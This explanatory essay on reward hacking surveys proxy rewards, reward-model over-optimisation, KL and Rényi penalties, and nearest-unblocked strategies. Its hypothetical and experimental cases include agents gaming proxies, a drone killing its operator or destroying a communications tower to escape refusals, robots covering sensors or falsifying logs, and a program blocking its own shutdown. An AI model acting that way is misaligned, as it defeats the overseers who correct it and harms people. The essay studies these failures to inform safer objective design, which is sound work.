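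Safe simplifications become even rarer once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot uses the safe proxy [1, 1, 0] again. One policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy score (0.6 against 0.5) but the lower true reward (0.6 against 1.5), so the proxy is now hackable.

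Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal expected rewards lie on flat, parallel surfaces. If the surfaces of two reward functions point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

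The problem remains if the robot is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, but restricting it to a finite list of policies avoids it, because some unhackable proxy then always exists that differs from the true reward and is not constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the theorem for finite lists, which fails if the action counts of all the listed policies lie on a single line. It also extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right objective but a faulty model of the world. For example, a robot that counts injuries in full but underestimates how often people step into its path can rank two policies in the wrong order.

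Skalse and colleagues define a simplification more narrowly than an unhackable proxy. A simplification may turn some preferences into ties, but it must keep every existing tie and never reverse a preference. If the true rewards are [1, 2, 4], the proxy [0, 2, 4] is a simplification, because its only change is to make cleaning and not cleaning the attic tie. The safe proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen.

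Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackable is strict, "arguably too strict". It covers disagreements between the proxy and the true reward in either direction, so a proxy that rewards washing dishes is hackable if some policy would wash fewer dishes but solve climate change. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy, and overlooking it does no damage. The definition also doesn't account for how likely an optimiser is to encounter a pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, or how much the true reward would fall. They suggest that later work could disregard small reversals or estimate how often large ones would occur. Until then, calling a proxy hackable means that harm is possible, and they note that designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

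Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict test, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as a system's current behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy does. If optimising one of these proxies gives a content feed a true reward of 14.1, the proxy is hackable when the feed's current true reward is 16, but not when it is 8.

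This is closer to what most designers want to know, but the correlation covers only situations that arise under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in other situations, and a strong optimiser may well reach those situations.

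## How stronger optimisation changes the result

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of what happens when stronger optimisers pursue a faulty proxy. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated settings and trained agents of different strengths on each proxy. They then scored every agent on a true reward not used in its training.

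Depending on the setting, the agent drives some of the cars on a road network, sets social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. In the main comparison, strength meant the size of the agent's neural network. The ratio of the largest network's size to the smallest's varied across settings, from a hundred to ten thousand.

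| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weight | No | No |
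| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces financial cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse on the true reward for five of the nine proxies: one of the four wrong weightings, three of the four wrong measures and the single case of wrong scope. In four of the five, the true reward fell suddenly. Networks up to a certain size behaved acceptably, but the behaviour of larger ones was qualitatively different. Pan and colleagues call this shift a phase transition. Extrapolating from the smaller networks' results would not have predicted it.

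### A car that stops so that traffic speeds up

One of these sudden changes happened where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective favours short average journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds mean shorter journey times. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, slowing the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

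A made-up example shows why this raises the proxy. Suppose 20 cars each have 5 km to go. If the last car merges, they all average 50 km/h and arrive in six minutes. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 60 km/h and arrive in five minutes, so average speed rises to 57 km/h. But if the stopped car is stuck for an hour, the average journey takes at least 7.75 minutes. Average journey time keeps rising the longer that car waits, while its being stationary lowers average speed by at most one-twentieth.

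### Wrong weights and wrong measures

Putting too little weight on health in the epidemic did no damage in the main comparison. This fits the earlier finding that a cost term matters only through the choices it changes. The objective still included health, so the policies that controlled the epidemic may still have scored highest at the lower weight. Pan and colleagues did not test that explanation, though, and underweighting lane changes did do damage.

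The pattern suggests that a term with the wrong weight is safer than a wrong or missing term, but nine proxies are too few to establish this. If the kind of fault made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as one in four versus three in four, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time.

An optimiser can also become stronger in ways other than network size. In Riverraid, putting too little weight on smooth movement was harmless as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell. In traffic, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy score roughly unchanged. More testing for infections, which gave the epidemic agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. The other three proxies that look harmless in the table might also fail if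 the optimiser were strengthened in some other way.

Two of the five failures depend on whose objective counts as the true one. In the epidemic, larger networks tightened restrictions before hospitals began to fill, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. These networks scored lower on the true reward because the researchers had included a penalty for the political damage of restricting people who could see no reason for it. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, this costs the patient more overall. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger network.

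Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. They tested three detectors on five tasks, and each detector did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one task.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models often learn the reward from people's choices between answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The network that predicts those choices, called a reward model, is also a proxy, because it has seen a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as a language model is optimised more strongly for such a reward.

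Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as a stand-in for people. They treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

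They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they tracked how far the new policy π had moved from the original policy π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

The logarithm compares how likely the two policies are to give an answer, and the sum averages this over the answers that the new policy gives. The KL divergence is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the new policy ever gives an answer that the original never would.

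With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting value at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. The proxy score keeps rising meanwhile, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

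Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with the nine-proxy experiments, where larger networks caused harm. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models could already write competent answers before optimisation began.

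Answer length shows how the fall can happen. If longer answers are usually better in a reward model's training examples, the model may learn that longer is always better. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

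### What later experiments added

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made the problem worse.

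Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data lets a developer go. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Once K passes about log M, moving further from the original policy brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation.

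Tests of the part about data used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true scores, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score grew as the formula predicts, though plain log M fitted about equally well in several tests. Under either formula, more data helps slowly, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments reweighted or selected from answers written by a fixed model, so they don't show whether the same law holds when training changes the model.

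All these curves describe an average score, which can hide harm to a few people. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on rewards computed from images, found that the success rate can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. Checking for a fall in the overall true score would miss this. A delivery robot could likewise complete more of its deliveries while hitting more wheelchair users, and score better on any measure that mostly counts deliveries.

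### The penalty for departing from a reference model

The usual protection against over-optimisation is another cost term. The developer picks a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training, and trains the new policy to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The divergence penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors should be small. The weight β sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence.

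Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0.

| Share of the better answer | KL divergence | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, giving the better answer 73% of the time is best. At β = 0.1, the optimum is so close to 100% that the scores agree to two decimal places. The general solution, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives for any finite set of options, is:

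new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(reward of y ÷ β)

The odds between two answers are therefore their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward ÷ β). For the two answers above, the odds become about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Like any weight, β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

The exponential works just as strongly on the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model gives a piece of dangerous advice once in a million answers, and the reward model wrongly scores that advice 2 points above everything else. At β = 1, the new policy gives the advice about seven times in a million. At β = 0.1, it gives the advice almost every time, with odds of 485 to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes the general point that this reweighting can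 amplify errors when the learned reward departs from true quality.

The penalty also leaves some probability on every answer that the reference model might give, including the dangerous advice. This preserves variety, but how much depends on β. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward creates the pressure to settle on a few high-scoring answers, so the penalty can only push back against that pressure and needs careful tuning.

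Gao and colleagues tried several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

### When the penalty permits empty gains

Even a strict KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true value plus an error and examines how often large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed if that chance shrinks at least exponentially. Financial losses are a common example of heavy tails, while the normal distribution has light tails.

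"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, that policy's true value is hardly better than the reference model's.

A policy can raise its average proxy reward by very rarely giving an answer that the proxy greatly overrates. Suppose an answer is worthless but has a proxy reward of t, and the new policy gives it with probability 10/t and otherwise copies the reference model. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10, whatever t is. The added penalty depends on how often the reference model gives such an answer.

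| Proxy reward t | New probability | KL if reference probability is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if it is exp(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain of 10 takes less and less divergence as the errors get larger, so no value of β prevents it. With the light tail, the divergence stays near 10.

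The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which leaves room for true value to improve. They also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

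Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring thousands of texts, some made of random word fragments and some written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. The researchers also searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. A policy that produced that text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward for a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed worse errors.

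Capping the reward is a simple remedy because it removes the heavy tail, but it also hides real extremes, such as a trading program's ruinous losses.

### Errors that depend on quality

The gold scores of Gao's language models fell, even though the light tails of the reward model's errors should have prevented this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of true value, so the features that wrongly raised the reward model's scores also made the answers worse.

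They give an example in which light-tailed errors average zero at every level of quality and still do damage. True value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error is zero for answers whose value is above 1 or below −1, and has a standard deviation of 2 for the middling answers in between. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with a lucky error, so choosing ever higher scores doesn't find ever better answers. (The paper says that true value tends to 0. It should tend to 1, the top of the middling range, but the improvement stops in either case.)

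In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same question without a KL penalty, looking at what happens to the true goal when only high proxy scores are selected. They too found that the answer depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

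Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. If both are normally distributed around zero, and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal among options with a proxy score above m is approximately:

m × (variance of goal + covariance) ÷ (variance of proxy)

With a variance of 4 for the goal, 1 for the error and no covariance, this is 0.8m, so harder selection keeps helping. The condition that the goal varies more than the error matters because, without it, harder selection can make things worse even when both tails are light. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the same expression gives −0.25m.

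Majka and El-Mhamdi also built a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is near zero, its minimum, so selecting higher proxy scores drives the goal towards zero. For one setting of the tail, doubling the proxy-score threshold cuts the goal's average value to about a quarter. The average falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat less heavy, so the heaviness of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

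### Penalties that react to rare answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to the catastrophic result by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the sum of π(y)² ÷ π₀(y) over all answers. Squaring the new probability heavily penalises giving an answer far more often than the reference model does, even if the answer remains rare. In the heavy-tailed column of the table above, the order-2 divergence is about 4.6 in every row, so larger errors no longer reduce the divergence needed to achieve the gain.

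Limiting this divergence provably limits how far the proxy reward can rise for a broad family of heavy tails. The family excludes tails as heavy as 1/t², so the guarantee does not cover the worst cases.

The researchers trained a small language model on a proxy reward raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing their order. Scores from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The same contrast appeared when the language model searched for nonsensical strings that fool a reward model.

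These results are encouraging, but the judge was another reward model rather than people. The researchers also kept β at 1 throughout. For any given policy, a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is at least as large as the KL divergence, so some of the stability could come simply from a stricter penalty.

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in each situation. If a delivery robot steers very slightly further left than before at every step, each action is almost the same, but within a minute the robot is in the road. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore penalise differences in how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. They measure these differences with the chi-squared divergence, which rises and falls with the order-2 Rényi divergence.

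They proved that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* explains that the penalty's strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. This factor is 0.87 when r is 0.5, and still 0.44 when r is 0.9. Setting the penalty's strength correctly requires an estimate of r, and so some information about the true reward.

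Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations that Pan and colleagues used, and on a language model. In all four, penalising differences in the situations reached gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions. In some, the researchers struggled to find any penalty on actions that both prevented reward hacking and allowed a real improvement.

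Both methods measure safety by distance from a reference policy, so the choice of that policy matters as much as the choice of divergence. If a delivery robot's current policy injures four people a month, a penalty for departing from it discourages both a reckless new policy and one that would injure nobody.

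## Ways round a penalty meant to protect people

A penalty for leaving a reference policy applies to everything an optimiser does. Designers often add a narrower penalty for a particular harmful behaviour they have noticed. The optimiser then switches to whichever plan now ranks first, which may do the same harm in a way the new penalty doesn't cover.

Suppose the delivery robot's fastest route runs past a school. Its designers want it to go slowly there, so they penalise driving fast on the pavement outside. The robot has three plans:

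| Plan | No penalty | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race along the pavement | 100 | 50 | −900 |
| Race through the school car park | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Go slowly | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Any penalty above 2 points makes the robot switch to racing through the car park. Raising the penalty from 50 to 1,000 changes nothing, because it doesn't apply there. To make the robot go slowly, the designers also have to penalise racing through the car park by more than 38 points.

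AI safety researchers call the car park plan a nearest unblocked strategy. It resembles the blocked plan because similar plans also get the robot past the school quickly, and so score almost as high. If further variants score 96, 94 and so on down to 62, the designers have to block 20 plans before the robot slows down, and each patch lowers the robot's score by only 2 points.

Something similar happened in the early 1980s, when Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules made players hold some ships back from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged front-line ships. The rules allowed such swaps, but players had made them only in desperation. The organisers then changed the rules so that swapping took longer. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they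 closed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

### Three ways round a cost term

An optimiser can keep a cost term low without protecting anyone. It can do harm that the term's definition leaves out, or corrupt the measurement so that harm within the definition goes unrecorded. It can also remove whatever triggers the term, such as the people who might get hurt or the official who reports injuries.

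With a weight of 25 points per injury, the delivery robot did best at 20 km/h, where it made 200 deliveries and injured four people a month. Each way round the term lets it drive at its top speed of 30 km/h instead:

| Behaviour | Actual injuries | Injuries counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 20 km/h | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Pass so close that people fall while jumping clear, when the term counts only collisions | 9 | 0 | 300 |
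| Cover the sensor that records collisions | 9 | 0 | 300 |
| Frighten everyone off the pavement | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Raising the weight doesn't help, because the last three scores would be the same even at 25,000. A wider definition would include the people who fall, and a record the robot can't reach, such as a hospital's, would solve the problem of the covered sensor. Neither repair helps when the robot has emptied the pavement, because the count of zero injuries is correct. The harm in that case is that people have lost the use of the pavement, which the objective doesn't measure.

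### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Two of these methods appear in a well-known story about a military drone, a thought experiment that the US Air Force never ran, even in simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, and many people took it for a real test. The blogger Willison (2023) posted an extract from the society's summary, in which the human's refusals "were interfering with its higher mission".

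Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (2023) reports that the society added a correction on 2 June. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied the simulation took place. Full Fact had no further details of the thought experiment and did not know where it originated.

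In the story, a drone learns to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator has the final say on each attack. When the operator forbids an attack, the drone kills the operator. Further training teaches it not to kill the operator, so it destroys the communication tower the operator uses.

The story has no numbers, but those from the school example fit it. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, the operator forbids attacks on four, and destroying the tower uses a missile worth 2 points.

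| Plan | Original objective | With a 1,000-point penalty for killing the operator | Original objective, if every attack needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the operator | 100 | −900 | 0 |
| Destroy the tower | 98 | 98 | −2 |
| Obey | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The drone can stop receiving refusals by killing the operator who issues them or by destroying the tower that transmits them. The new penalty covers only the operator's death, so destroying the tower avoids it.

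As the last column shows, the drone gains by cutting off the operator only if it may attack when it receives no reply. If it needs a "yes" for each site, it needs the operator and the tower. But it could then score 100 again by corrupting the measurement, sending the operator false images that make all ten sites look like proper targets.

The story also assumes that the drone knows that the refusals come from a particular person, where that person is and how the orders reach it, and that it can fire at things other than missile sites. If it learned by trial and error, its simulator must have included an operator and a tower that it could destroy, and must have kept awarding points afterwards. A drone that plans with a model of the world could work out these steps without trying them, but only if its model included the operator's role. Full Fact cites a BBC report that defence and AI experts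 were very sceptical of the original claims.

The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but the plan it describes does rank first under such an objective if all these assumptions hold.

### What the general argument assumes

The argument that designers will keep running into unblocked strategies rests on three premises.

An agent can find a way round a penalty only if it searches for plans by their consequences. If the designers block one plan, another that leads to the same result can take its place. By contrast, a robot that follows a fixed list of streets stops if someone closes one of them. The search can also happen during training. The networks that parked cars on a slip road to raise average speed did not have to calculate that average as they drove, because training had already favoured behaviour that raised it.

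The domain also has to be rich, meaning that nobody can list every plan that resembles the blocked one. Noughts and crosses is not rich. If an agent may not play in the centre, which lies on four winning lines, anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none of them lies on as many. But if designers tell a program to make people happy and forbid it to give them heroin, it can probably find another drug with much the same effect, because chemistry is a rich domain.

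Designers have some control over how many options an optimiser can choose from. For example, they could check and approve 30 routes for a delivery robot and let it choose only from those. The robot would then miss any good route that nobody had thought to approve.

The last premise is that the designers have not fully specified what people value. Chess has too many positions to list, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody needs to keep patching its definition of winning. Harm has no such definition. The word "poisonous", for example, covers an extremely complicated set of molecules.

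Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the same difficulty affects values in general. Someone choosing a product may care about its price, safety, reliability, elegance and much else. Nobody can list all these criteria, measure each one and say exactly how much it should count. People are unaware of most of the values they use.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that every penalty will fail. A rough definition is good enough if it covers every harmful plan that would otherwise outscore the intended one. A penalty on driving fast within 100 metres of a school defines danger to children crudely, but it applies in the car park as well as on the pavement.

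### Learning from patches

Designers would not need a full specification if the agent could work out from their corrections what they meant. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers add a rule against breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they add a rule for blue vases, and then another for red. A robot that takes each rule literally may break a black vase next. One proposal is for the robot to treat these rules as examples and infer the general rule behind them, presumably that it should not break vases.

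A learner that prefers simple rules will do well here, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. In other cases the same preference is harmful. If people reward the robot by pressing a button, "reward comes when someone presses the button" is a simpler rule than any full account of what people want. A robot that learned this rule might manipulate or force people into pressing the button. It is also unclear how far a robot would generalise from a set of patches. Designers would like it to infer from a modest number of patches that it must not imprison small children, even if none of the patches mentions children.

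Language models have an advantage here because they learn from a vast amount of text in which people say what they object to. Heylighen expects that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that answer plausible.

But training can also generalise in harmful ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which language models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code then behaved badly in many other areas. The paper compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend, and judges six of them vulnerable to dangerous generalisation from training.

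### Whether enough terms make an objective safe

Arguments about AI objectives often turn into a game in which one person proposes a safe objective, another finds a loophole, the first adds a term, and so on until someone gives up. In *Chaining the evil genie*, titotal (2022) accepts that the game shows most objectives are flawed, but denies that it shows they are all catastrophic. To conclude that they all are, one has to assume that the chance of an AI taking over the world stays high however many terms people add. Adding terms is more like debugging if each one makes a takeover harder, so that the chance falls from 99% to 90% to 80% and so on.

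On this view, the designers only have to give every loophole a lower expected score than the intended plan. In the school example, the intended plan scores 60. If a harmful plan scores 100 when it works and 0 when it fails, it ranks first only if its chance of success is above 60%. A term that cuts this chance from 90% to 50% is therefore enough, even though the loophole remains.

This reasoning fails if success would bring an enormous score. Suppose a paperclip factory's program can either make a million paperclips in the ordinary way or try to seize the world's resources, with one chance in a trillion of making 10³⁰ paperclips. The attempt has an expected score of 10¹⁸, a trillion times that of the ordinary plan.

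A bounded goal removes this incentive by capping the score. If the program gets no credit beyond a million paperclips, an attempt to seize the world's resources has an expected score of a millionth of a point, compared with a million points for running the factory. By titotal's estimate, even a cap of a trillion paperclips would lower the expected score of a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude.

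A bounded goal can still favour drastic action if that makes success more certain. Suppose the ordinary plan has a 99% chance of making a million paperclips, and a plan that first stops anyone from switching the program off has a 99.9% chance. The second plan has the higher expected score. To avoid this, titotal suggests requiring only that the chance of success reach a given threshold. If the threshold is 95%, the two plans tie, so the objective no longer favours the drastic plan, but it doesn't penalise it either.

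Under a time limit, a program gets no credit for anything that happens after a deadline. It then has no reason to spend 20 years gathering power in secret, and deception helps it only if the benefit comes before the deadline. But it could still release something that keeps doing damage after the deadline, such as a self-replicating machine. It could also tamper with the clock, which would be another case of corrupting the measurement.

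With a death counter, the program can earn further points only if it has caused no deaths. The count can never go down, so saving five people doesn't make up for killing one. One version titotal suggests is to check whether each action has more than, say, a 90% chance of leading to a death. This check is too weak by itself, because ten independent actions that each have a 50% chance of killing someone would all pass it, yet the chance of at least one death would be 99.9%. Another of titotal's versions would catch this because it regularly assesses everything the program has done so far.

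The counter works more like a constraint than a weighted penalty, because no number of paperclips can outweigh a death. Its weakness is that after the first death the program can earn no more points whatever it does, so further deaths make no difference to its score.

These devices work better together. The deadline prevents a slow build-up of power, and the death counter rules out the self-replicating machine, which would eventually kill someone. A program could still try to control people without killing them, but titotal points out that trying to imprison or sedate billions of people would almost certainly kill at least one of them, even by accident.

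The argument is mainly about human extinction, and titotal concedes that ordinary harm is much harder to prevent. A delivery robot with a monthly target, a deadline and a death counter could still break people's legs. A trained system also may not adopt the objective its designers wrote, and other developers may not use one like it.

### Safeguards that share weaknesses

In the discussion below titotal's post, the commenter Lumpyproletariat objected that safeguards are not independent. If a wall of red bricks stops half of all attackers, a second wall of blue bricks behind it won't stop half of the rest, because whatever got through the first will probably get through the second. The same people devise all the safeguards, so an approach that none of them thought of could defeat all the safeguards at once.

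The numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there are ten safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1%. If they always fail together, it is 50%. Even a small overlap makes a large difference:

| Share of cases in which all ten hold or fail together | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5.1% |
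| 100% | 50% |

Dung and Mai make the same point with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai then looked for weaknesses that existing techniques share. Three techniques that fit easily into current practice are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. In their analysis, extreme or sudden progress in AI could make all three fail. People cannot reliably rate work far beyond their own skill, and after a sudden jump in capability, the AI that supplies the ratings or answers could be too weak for the model it is training. All three could also fail if a system learns early on to fake good behaviour, or if checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Debate, in which AI systems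 argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, differ more in their weaknesses. Of the seven weaknesses Dung and Mai considered, these two clearly share only dangerous generalisation. They call their analysis exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that the two techniques work together.

If a robot's own log supplies the figures for injuries, deaths and complaints, one false log defeats the separate penalties for all three. Designers would get more protection by taking the figures from a hospital, an insurer and the people on the street.

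Some safeguards, such as a strict time limit, also work against many kinds of attack at once. When Lumpyproletariat compared the safeguards to the defences of medieval France, titotal replied that conquering the country in one second would be close to impossible for anyone who did not already have something like a "supernuke". The builders of an AI also have direct access to it, an advantage no medieval king had over an invading army.

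### What tight limits cost

Another commenter, Mauricio, objected that strict limits make an AI less useful. A program that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning, and one with only small goals cannot solve a problem that nobody knows how to break into small parts. In reply, titotal argued that loose limits already remove most of the danger, so a planning program could consider the next 100 years instead of the next minute. Lawsuits and regulation also give developers reasons to accept some limits.

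Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers must give up to make a system safe. Building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would prevent an AI catastrophe, but the tax is so high that many developers would refuse to do it. The usefulness objection is therefore also a safety objection, because a limit protects nobody if developers remove it to keep up with competitors.

The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. A delivery robot loses little from a monthly target and a speed limit. A program that plans a country's energy supply for the next 50 years has to look far ahead and pursue large goals, so limits of this kind would be either too loose to protect people or too tight for the program to do its job. A few well-chosen limits are probably better than a long list, as a third commenter, Chris Leong, suggested.

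### Preferences over actions

The objectives discussed so far mostly score outcomes, such as completed deliveries or destroyed missile sites. A utility function can also score an agent's actions, or the whole history of what it did and what followed.

An objective that deducts a point for every lie told anywhere favours telling one lie to prevent ten. An agent that judges each of its actions separately, and counts a lie against the action itself, would not tell that lie. Similarly, if the drone judges each shot by whether the operator approved it, it gains nothing by destroying the tower, and the shot at the tower is itself a violation.

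Designers could in principle build a rule-following agent from one that optimises only for outcomes. For example, if one trading program optimises only for profit, a second could score 1 point for making the first program's chosen trade when that trade is legal, and 1 point for making no trade when it is illegal. Any other action would score zero.

If the first program chooses insider trading, the second does nothing instead of searching for a similar trade that the law doesn't cover. However, the first program's top choice may already be a harmful but legal trade, and the second would then copy it. Designers therefore still have to define which actions are acceptable, but an optimiser no longer searches for gaps in their definition.

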